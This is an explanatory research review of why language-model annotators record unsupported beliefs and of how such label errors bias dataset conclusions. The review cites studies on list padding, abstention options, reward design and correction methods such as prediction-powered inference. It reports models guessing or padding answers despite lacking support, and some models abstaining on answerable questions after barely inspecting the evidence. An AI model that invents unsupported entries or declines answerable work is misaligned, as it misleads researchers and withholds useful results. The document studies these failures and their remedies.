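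Required fields in a form can also make an instruction ineffective. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models Usman tested, though with only ten trials each.

### Many blanks to fill

Asking a model to fill in nine fields for each of 1,142 utterances may also encourage it to write something in every field. No experiment seems to have varied the number of fields in a dialogue annotation task. The closest evidence comes from lists with a minimum length.

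In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open-weight models 558 real documents and asked them to list items such as the requests in an email or the drugs in a medical case report. The main comparison used documents with fewer items than the form's stated minimum of three or five. Without a stated minimum, 34.5% of lists were too long. With one, 55.4% were, even though the software would have accepted a shorter list. When a document had enough items, stating the minimum did not lengthen the lists, so the empty slots caused the increase.

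In one case, an email contained a single request, but the form called for at least three. The model returned the request, a sentence of background and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". All three appear in the email, so checking that each entry occurs in the source would not catch the two extra ones. The same check would miss about half of all the extra entries.

Barali and Paudel also tested several fixes:

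- A line saying that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average, but the share of real items that models left out rose from 17.0% to 24.3%.
- When software enforced the minimum, 90.1% of lists had too many entries. Allowing "N/A" cut this to 51.0%.
- Sending short lists back with the error message made things much worse. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the share of these lists with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%.

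Letting that model reason first didn't help either. Its reasoning mentioned the shortage in almost nine out of ten padded answers.

The search-task prompt sets no minimum, so any pressure from its nine blanks is probably weaker. Researchers could test for this pressure directly by removing some blanks and checking whether the rate of unsupported entries falls in the rest.

### An option to record that the text is silent

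In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested annotators that always had a "cannot determine" option. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave those people the names of 995 public figures or matched control names. Some texts contradicted what is known about the public figure. Others left out the facts that the annotator had to label, so the only valid answer was "cannot determine".

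All three models in the study followed the text whenever it contradicted their knowledge. When the text didn't give a person's occupation, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, but never did so for invented names. Given only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it labelled her occupation as entertainment. Of Luna's 359 unsupported labels for occupation, age and country, 354 were true of the celebrity, so a fact-check would have passed nearly all of them.

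Adding one sentence to the prompt changed Luna's rate considerably. A promised bonus for every specific answer raised it to 29.3%. A warning that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place raised it to 25.7%, presumably because a remembered fact looks like an accurate answer. A reminder that the person might only share a name with a celebrity lowered it to zero, but also made Luna too cautious about gender. Accuracy on texts that indicated gender with a pronoun fell from 85.9% to 77.7%.

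These results show that an exit option can work very well with current models, at least on short texts with simple questions. They don't show how a model would fill gaps about an unknown searcher in an unknown building, where it would have no remembered facts to draw on, only general expectations about offices and boxes.

Offering a model a way to abstain can also reduce accuracy when the source settles the question. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems with the answer options "true" and "false", then added "unknown". Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, although every problem had a definite answer. Adding a random word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect, and one model's stated reason for choosing the word was that it served as a placeholder for uncertainty.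 Adding "unknown" to multiple-choice questions made little difference.

Much of the models' caution was reasonable, although Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have answered many of the questions they declined. When the researchers removed the option to decline, the models got about 66% of those questions right. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so a model that could answer a third of the questions and guessed the rest would also score about 66%.

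### Interpretation and the researcher's definitions

Models can add interpretation even when journalists ask them to extract information from documents. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 news stories, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that cites passages from uploaded documents) five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific. They gave each tool 10, 100 or 300 documents at a time, but ChatGPT couldn't take 300.

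Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The reported rates were 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The methods and results differ on which of the first two gave 10 responses and which gave 15, so their separate rates are uncertain. The models fabricated several quotations but rarely invented people or numbers. Most errors were either unsupported descriptions of a source, such as a claim that an article was "written for a general audience", or opinions stated as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok given without attribution.

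That second error would be serious in a record of who believes what, because it could record a director's mistaken belief as a fact about the building. One author labelled all the responses, and the tools date from mid-2025, so the study is better evidence for the kinds of error than for how often they occur. Even on the most specific question, ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated no matter how many documents they had.

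A model can also add unsupported labels because it understands a category differently from the researcher. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, using five sets of online messages, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their plain-language account, gives the example of "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in a gaming forum but not as hate speech under a definition that requires an attack on a protected group.

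Nine models were asked to explain each concept in their own words. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition labelled that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after removing differences between datasets). Supplying the correct definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

Casanova and colleagues also emphasise that better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when they saw just the name of the category. This figure is harder to interpret because it seems to include some prompts with deliberately wrong definitions. The published counts imply that each error appears under eight prompts, but the study had only five kinds of helpful prompt.

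The models partly followed the researchers' definitions, applying the label too rarely when the definition was narrow and too often when it was broad. Their stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so it couldn't be used to detect a mismatch. All nine models are well behind today's best, which may follow definitions somewhat more closely.

In the search task, the human annotators and the models worked from different definitions of a commitment. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz trained the annotators to record one only when someone explicitly agreed to a specific action. The models' prompt defines it more loosely, as agreement to one's "responsibilities, actions, and expected contributions". A model that records the searcher's commitment to finding boxes is following its instructions, but the entry may still count as unsupported under the human annotators'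 stricter definition.

### Second-order beliefs

Three of the nine fields concern what one person thinks the other believes or what they both believe. People rarely say such things aloud, so an annotator has to infer them, and these fields probably contain more unsupported entries than the others. The published counts don't separate the fields, so nobody has shown this for the search task. A count by field would also be hard to interpret, because the only example of an unsupported belief in the judges' instructions is a second-order one, which may have made the judges quicker to flag entries of this type.

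*XToM* (2025), a question-answering test of reasoning about false beliefs in several languages, instead found that most models were more accurate on second-order questions than on first-order ones. But answering a question about a belief is different from deciding unprompted that a belief is worth recording.

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, designed an annotation scheme that makes this decision explicit. It covers the MapTask dialogues, the same conversations between people with slightly different maps that they later used to test whether models notice misunderstandings. For each expression such as "the parked van", GPT-5 first recorded which landmark the speaker meant. It then worked through five yes-or-no questions about the listener:

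1. Is the speaker only asking whether such a landmark exists?
2. Does the dialogue give enough evidence to infer the listener's interpretation?
3. Did the listener take up the expression without asking for it to be repeated or explained?
4. Did the listener link it to a particular landmark?
5. Is the listener merely imagining a landmark that is missing from their own map?

GPT-5 could fill in the listener's landmark only if it answered "yes" to the fourth question, and it also had to give a short reason based on the dialogue. Of 13,077 expressions, 26% were "pending", meaning that the listener was not recorded as having settled on a landmark. One of the authors checked 504 expressions and found no GPT-5 error in 94.4% of them. Its most common error was missing a listener's implicit confirmation that they had identified a landmark, which is the opposite of adding an unsupported belief.

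The scheme should not get all the credit for this, because GPT-5 is a stronger model than those in the search-task study and had both maps and a fixed list of landmarks to choose from. But the maps also contributed to a failure. In one dialogue, the person giving directions mistook the finish for the start, and the two people misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation. GPT-5 missed the misunderstanding. The researchers think this was partly because it could see both maps and overestimated how much each person knew.

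### Hesitations and earlier entries

The only evidence that hesitations trigger unsupported beliefs is a single "uh" before o3-mini's entry about the director's goal. The prompt may contribute, since the model must classify each utterance as a question, statement, request, offer, promise, acknowledgement or greeting, with no category for thinking aloud. Li and colleagues note that "mmhmm", like "okay", is ambiguous in a transcript without intonation. A simple test would be to delete the "um"s and "uh"s from the transcripts and run the same models again.

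There is better evidence that a model's earlier entries can mislead it. In a test reported in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), ChatGPT tracked a situation that changed over several steps. It kept old errors more often as the number of steps grew, and it also changed correct entries when the new step described no change to them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their history already contained some. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) studied models with a long-term memory and traced the persistence of errors mainly to the updated memory itself. Repairing that memory worked better than repairing only the later questions that the error had affected.

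The search-task models faced a similar risk because each worked from its own earlier annotations of the state of the world. The one published test found no rise in discrepancies at later utterances, but it was too weak to be conclusive. A stronger test would give some models the correct prior state and compare their new entries with those of models that continued from their own annotations.

The format also makes beliefs easier to add than to remove. The model is prompted to decide which beliefs to add and which to remove, but the record has no field for removals, and both worked examples only add beliefs. If a model wrongly records that a door is locked and later becomes less certain, writing "no change" leaves the false belief in the record.

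## Why models guess instead of recording nothing

A form without a blank option can push a model to invent an entry, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually invented reactions even when Usman's form let it record nothing, while GPT-5.5 never did. That difference has to come from the models, and probably from how their developers trained them. Researchers have studied the causes of guessing mainly by asking models factual questions, and have tested only a few of those causes on annotation, where the answer should come from a supplied text.

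### Learning how text usually continues

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a language model to give as much probability as possible to each next word in a huge collection of documents. After "I'm at the door but it's", the word "locked" becomes likely and "purple" unlikely, because that is how such sentences usually continue. A transcript in the prompt shifts these probabilities, often greatly. But pretraining includes no check on whether a sentence follows from the text before it or merely fits with it. If the searcher doesn't mention the lock, "the door is locked" is still an ordinary next sentence.

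Some evidence for this comes from annotation. In Wang and Song's test, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in missing occupations only for famous names, so it was drawing on associations from training. The search task has no famous names, and we don't know whether the unsupported beliefs there are statistically typical. Researchers could find out by asking the same models to fill in the record without the transcript and counting how many of the unsupported entries reappear.

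Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that predicting one word at a time isn't the root of the problem. They prove that a model which closely fits the distribution of its training text will make certain errors, even if the text contains none. The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to read a statement and decide whether it is valid. A language model can do the easier task by checking whether it gives the statement a high enough probability, so its mistakes there set a lower limit on its mistakes in writing:

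```
err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ
```

Here `err` is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and `err_iiv` is how often it misjudges whether a statement is valid when half are valid and half are random errors. V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of errors, so the ratio of V's size to E's is small when there are far more errors than valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies in the text. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small.

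Birthdays illustrate the result because they follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already covered facts of this kind.

No general pattern reveals whether a particular door is locked, just as none reveals a person's birthday. But the theorem doesn't predict how many unsupported beliefs an annotator will record, because "I don't know" is a valid response in the proof and an annotator can always write "no change". Kalai and colleagues also leave out errors that nobody can judge from the prompt and response alone. Some of the search-task errors are of this kind, because the ground truth drew on video that the models never saw.

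### The arithmetic of guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further on instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers. This stage could teach the model to respond "I don't know" instead of guessing, but often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

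One possible explanation is the way researchers score models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while a blank scores 0. Guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero, even when a model guesses a birthday with a one-in-365 chance of being right. A developer who trains and selects models to do well on such tests will tend to end up with models that guess.

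Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for an error and to state the threshold t in the instructions. The average score for a guess is then:

```
p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)
```

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would score as follows:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
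| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

The penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two real results. *FinCutBench* (2026) contains 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial events from January to September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose an answer, it was right 53.8% of the time. When "I don't know" was added as an option, it chose that 96.4% of the time and was right on 98.4% of the questions it answered. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the model gets 53.8 points per hundred questions without the extra option and 3.5 with it. If each error loses 3 points, it gets −85 without the option and about 3 with it.

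Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, that answer could still score lower than a fair answer with invented content. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 5% of its Intelligence Index, a composite ranking of models, on whether models avoid guessing in one factual test, but most of the index's other tests are still pass-or-fail.

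The search-task score also implies a threshold. Every weight is 1, so an extra entry adds the same penalty as a missing one. If an entry has probability p of being in the ground truth, the expected penalty is 1 − p for recording it and p for leaving it out, so recording it is better whenever p is above 0.5. If an unsupported belief counted twice as much as an omission, the threshold would rise to two-thirds. But Kowalyshyn and Scheutz computed the score after the models had made their annotations, so it can't have influenced them. If scoring caused their models' guesses, it must have been scoring during training.

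### What happens when the reward changes

If the scoring argument is right, models should guess less after training with a reward that doesn't favour guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes such a reward, which gives one point for a correct answer or an open admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. After this training, the model abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of hard science questions, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. It could have earned full marks by abstaining every time. According to the paper, it still answered some questions because training began from a finished model, and the smallest change that earned the reward was to keep the confident answers and abstain on the rest.

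Other attempts worked less reliably. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a higher reward for abstaining cut one small model's wrong answers on multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same reward made an even smaller model abstain on every question. On open-ended questions the method failed because the models abstained too rarely for the reward to reinforce abstaining. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), models that search for information before answering refused 99.9% of the time when trained from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for refusing.

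*KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen under a fixed reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score better than the others. Early on, most of the groups that affect whether the model abstains contain only errors and abstentions. The abstentions always score higher in these groups, so training reinforces them. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

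So rewards clearly influence guessing, at least in small models, but penalising errors doesn't by itself teach a model what it doesn't know. Stating the penalty in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests the wording Kalai and colleagues proposed on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models abstained about as often whatever threshold the prompt stated. Adding a line to the prompt made them abstain more, but the rate still didn't follow the threshold. Larger models may do better.

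All of these experiments used question answering or search. In the closest evidence for annotation, Wang and Song made Luna guess more by promising a bonus for specific answers. The promise was in the prompt, so the result doesn't show how scoring during training affects guessing.

### Signals for what the model knows

A model may guess even when its internal activity indicates that it doesn't know the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asked a question, features for declining to answer were active by default, but features for familiar names suppressed them. The model therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to guess the sport of Michael Batkin, an invented person.

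This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the familiar name switched off the default even though the model didn't have the answer.

Luna's guesses about celebrities fit this account, but Wang and Song looked only at Luna's labels, so they can't show that the same mechanism caused the guesses.

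For the search task, a useful signal would indicate that the transcript doesn't answer the question. Familiarity can't do this, because doors and boxes are always familiar, whether or not the transcript establishes where they are. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes something closer to the signal needed. It reports that reasoning models (models trained to work through problems in writing before answering) internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet their answers often don't indicate when a problem can't be solved. If the same were true of dialogue annotation, the model would already contain much of the information needed to write "no change". There seems to be no published test of this.

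### Abstention and reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. It counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the missing information or declined to answer. The category closest to annotation is "underspecified context", where the text lacks a detail that the question needs. For example, a user gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

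Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to almost no correct abstentions on a set of medical cases. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of one model, Tülu 3, from successive stages of its later training. That training improved abstention in most categories but made it worse for underspecified context. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few examples of questions with missing details.

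Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the same models before reasoning training and found that abstention had dropped by 24% on average, even though working through a problem could reveal what's missing. The reasoning often included doubts, but the final answer was still definite. In one maths problem with a missing detail, the model made up the detail and solved the problem. Letting the models reason for longer improved their accuracy, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse.

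The researchers attribute the 24% drop to reasoning training, which rewards models for correctly answering problems that have an answer. This explanation is plausible and similar to the scoring argument. However, the drop comes from only two models from early 2025, and results were mixed when the researchers varied how much OpenAI's o1 reasoned.

More recent models are much better at abstaining when a form offers the option. *EarthRecord* (2026) is the closest test to annotation here, because models answer questions about land changes from decades of satellite images and can enter "insufficient evidence" in every field. That was the right answer to 12 of the questions, and each model tried each question three times. Ten models chose it in at least 30 of the 36 attempts. Kimi K2.5 chose it in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5, but both are from an older generation.

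Some of the newer models abstain too readily. GPT-6 Astra answered "insufficient evidence" in 38.8% of its attempts at answerable questions that required recognising something in the images. It declined 25 of those questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of the 25 right every time. When Astra abstained, it had usually made only a few tool calls and opened no images. An annotator could make the same mistake by writing "no change" after barely reading the dialogue, and counting only unsupported beliefs would make that annotator look careful.

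Counting abstentions is also harder in free text than in a form. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives an example in which one way of coding a model's replies counted 20% of them as abstentions and another counted 1%. A field that contains either a belief or "no change" avoids this problem.

### Current guessing rates

The most up-to-date figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced for Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, and models must answer them without tools. The firm takes all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. It calls this the hallucination rate:

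```
incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)
```

These are the rates reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) in October and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) in November:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | November |
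| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October |

A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't get right, not to half of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so it was wrong on about 5% of all questions. The best model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% correctly. Its net score of 67 (correct minus incorrect answers, per hundred questions) implies that it got about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, so even the model with the most correct answers usually guesses on questions it can't answer.

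The guessing rate also depends on how much the model reasons. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Carbon guesses 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort. This fits the finding that more reasoning can reduce abstention, though it is only one model.

These figures don't measure how often models form unsupported beliefs, because AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts, and a wrong answer may come from a false memory that the model had no reason to doubt. An annotator is given the source, so it doesn't need to recall anything. A model's guessing rate on one test can also be a poor predictor of its rate on another. GPT-6 Astra guessed on half of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer but chose "I don't know" for nearly all of the recent financial questions.

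### Whether guessing is unavoidable

Some researchers argue that no amount of training can eliminate hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Xu (2025) reasons that developers can correct a model that misremembers its training data, but past experience can't guarantee that the model will generalise correctly to cases it has never seen, and in an open world new situations and tasks keep appearing. Xu uses the example of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered.

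A model can abstain instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

Xu accepts that this reply works against some earlier proofs of inevitability, which relied on problems no system can solve. But he thinks a system that abstained whenever an answer wasn't stored would be useless. If someone tells a machine that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, it should be able to work out 1 × 2 without being given the answer.

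A system that generalises will sometimes be wrong, as Xu argues, but it doesn't have to present every uncertain inference as settled, and his argument doesn't establish how often errors must occur. In the search task, Claude Sonnet 4 recorded several times as many unsupported beliefs as people without video did, so inevitability can't explain most of Claude's. Xu also accepts that hallucinations can become rare in a sufficiently restricted domain. Annotating a finished transcript is fairly restricted, because the annotator has to judge what a fixed text supports, not predict what is behind the next door.

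That judgement still requires some generalisation. An annotator that recorded only what people said outright would avoid most unsupported beliefs, but it would miss the shared goal of getting the green boxes, because the searcher only said "Okay."

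## What unsupported labels do to a dataset

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz think unsupported beliefs may be harmless while the model only annotates, and some hallucination benchmarks have a separate category for benign hallucinations. Whether these beliefs are harmless depends on how people use the labels. An unsupported label can go unused and mislead no one. But if a model adds such labels more often in one group than in another, the dataset will show a difference between the groups that doesn't exist, and more data will make that difference look more certain.

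### When the errors do no harm

The simplest case in which unsupported labels are safe is a field that neither people nor the model use. A researcher who only wants to know which room the searcher is in loses nothing if the model invents second-order beliefs, as long as the model doesn't use them either. In the search task, however, the model worked from its own earlier entries.

A reviewer can also prevent harm by removing errors, but unsupported beliefs are hard to spot because nothing in the transcript contradicts them. The reviewer has to notice that support is missing. In a preregistered experiment, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 350 crowdworkers made 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with a model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident, and people adopted enough of them to change the distribution of labels significantly.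 The tasks had several plausible answers, so accepting a suggestion wasn't necessarily a mistake, but a label that someone approved after seeing the model's answer is not an independent check on the model.

Even without a reviewer, a result can survive if the errors are unrelated to what the researcher is studying and the quantity of interest tolerates noise. Suppose a belief is truly present in a share π of utterances. The annotator finds every real instance but also adds the belief wrongly to a share f of the remaining utterances. The measured rate is then:

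```
measured = π + f·(1 − π)
```

If f is 10% everywhere, two groups with true rates of 10% and 20% appear to have rates of 19% and 28%. The gap only shrinks from 10 points to 9, so the groups can still be compared, but both rates are much too high. The overestimate is largest for rare beliefs. With f at 5%, a belief present in half of all utterances appears in 52.5% of them, while one present in 1% appears in almost 6%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses the same problem for estimates of how much online content breaks a platform's rules.

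### A difference that does not exist

Now let the error rate differ between two groups of teams. The belief is truly present in 10% of utterances in both, but the annotator adds it wrongly to 5% of the remaining utterances in group A and 15% in group B:

```
Group A: 10% + 5% × 90%  = 14.5%
Group B: 10% + 15% × 90% = 23.5%
```

The 9-point gap comes entirely from the annotator. With 1,000 independent utterances in each group, the gap would be more than five standard errors from zero, far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yet the annotator labels 91% of utterances correctly, which many researchers would consider good enough.

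Error rates could easily differ between groups. One group might say "yes" and "okay" more often, and the examples in the search-task prompt teach models to read beliefs into such replies. Errors were uneven in Wang and Song's test, where GPT-5.6 Luna filled in missing occupations only for famous names. A researcher using those labels would conclude that texts about people with famous names mention their jobs more often.

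Labeling errors can distort a comparison between groups even when they don't lean one way overall. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case that amounts to scoring one group half a point too high and the other group half a point too low. The average error is zero, but the gap between the groups is wrong by a full point.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. An annotator that flipped 15% of the labels at random gave an estimate of 0.62. Another was right 93.6% of the time but missed more side effects among patients on the drug, which gave 0.37. A third was right 93.8% of the time but missed more among the other patients, which gave 1.43. The last two annotators missed side effects and did not invent any, but invented side effects also bias the comparison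 if they are more common in one group.

Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight models. In a trial of a literacy programme in American primary schools, the estimated effect on pupils' essays was 0.44 with human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The model that agreed best with the human scores did not come closest to the original effect. In a study of Russian state television, human coders had linked the country's officials to good economic news more than to bad, but two of the models gave the opposite result. The reanalysis can't show who was right, because the original coders may have made mistakes too, but it does show that the choice of model can change a study's finding.

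### How often models change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion because of their choice of model, prompt or settings. They call this "LLM hacking", whether it is deliberate or accidental. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, such as detecting hate speech or deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

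They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, for example in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. A conclusion from the model's labels counted as wrong if the difference was significant with only one of the two sets of labels, or significant with both but in opposite directions. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

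| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Larger models missed fewer real differences, but the rate of false differences stayed between 26% and 33% across all 18 models. Random labels rarely created a false difference, because noise hides differences. This suggests that many of the models' false differences came from errors that followed a pattern, as in the example with the two groups. Others were borderline results, where a few changed labels could determine whether a difference was significant. When the human labels gave a result close to the significance threshold, the risk of a false difference approached 70%. Even when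 a model got the significance and direction of a difference right, its estimate of the size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

By choosing among models and prompts, a researcher could find a difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was none. With only the seven best models, the researcher could still do so for 69.7%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

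It was hard to predict which conclusions would be wrong. A regression on the likely causes explained only 15% of the variation in risk. Of that 15%, more than half came from whether there was a significant difference to find, 21% from the task, 10% from how close the result was to the significance threshold, and 8% from the accuracy of the labels. Whether the prompt was detailed or included examples accounted for about 0.1%. In one task, a model scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. Agreement between human annotators didn't predict the risk either, but the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so agreement varied too little to reveal much of a link.

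The study also compared 21 remedies, all of which use some human labels. The researchers chose texts for people to label in three ways: at random, by the model's stated lack of confidence, or with a second model that predicted errors. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with model labels, or mixed them and applied a statistical correction. For the six methods that involved model labels, they also tried three ways of choosing the model. The main results were:

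- With 100 human labels and no model, false differences appeared about 10% of the time.
- Mixing human and model labels without a correction left the rate between 30% and 38%.
- The best correction brought it down to about 5% with 100 human labels. But corrected estimates missed real differences far more often than the uncorrected mix did, by up to 60 percentage points.
- Choosing the model that did best on the human labels reduced the overall risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

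Using 1,000 human labels and no model worked best on average, with an overall risk of about 20%. The design favours this option, though, because the datasets had at most about 10,000 texts and the human sample could cover up to 70% of a dataset whose full set of human labels defined the right answer. Model labels should be more useful to someone with a million texts. The models are also old by now, so 31% is not an estimate for current ones. But the rate of false differences hardly fell from the weakest model to the strongest, so there is little reason to assume that better models have eliminated them.

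### Correcting the estimate with a checked sample

A researcher can estimate the annotator's bias from a random sample that people check, then subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version that makes no assumptions about the model. For an average, the formula is:

```
estimate = (1/N)·Σ f(x_j) + (1/n)·Σ (y_i − f(x_i))
```

The first sum covers N texts that only the model f has labelled. The second covers n randomly chosen texts that also have a human label y, and measures the model's average error.

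In the two-group example, suppose the model labels 10,000 utterances in each group and people check another 200 in each. In group A, they should find about 9 wrongly added beliefs, so the correction is −4.5 points, which lowers the estimate from 14.5% to 10%. In group B, they should find about 27, so the correction is −13.5 points and the estimate is again 10%.

The false difference disappears, but so does most of the precision. These are the expected results, with the margin for a 95% confidence interval:

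| Method | Group A | Group B | Difference | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 14.5% | 23.5% | 9 | ±1.1 |
| Human labels only | 10% | 10% | 0 | ±5.9 |
| Correction | 10% | 10% | 0 | ±5.6 |
| Correction with tuned weights | 10% | 10% | 0 | ±4.2 |

The plain correction is barely more precise than ignoring the model altogether. In group B, where the model makes more errors, it is actually less precise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the model's labels a weight λ:

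```
estimate = (1/n)·Σ y_i + λ·[(1/N)·Σ f(x_j) − (1/n)·Σ f(x_i)]
```

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best weights are about 0.68 for group A and 0.42 for group B, which give a margin of ±4.2 points. Reaching that margin without the model would take about 400 human labels per group, so using the model halves the human work. But the study would still probably miss a real difference of 3 points, and halving the margin again would take roughly four times as many checks. This loss of precision helps explain why the corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested missed so many real differences.

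Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, applies the same idea to regressions. In its simplest form, it replaces each label with:

```
ỹ = f(x) + (R/p)·(y − f(x))
```

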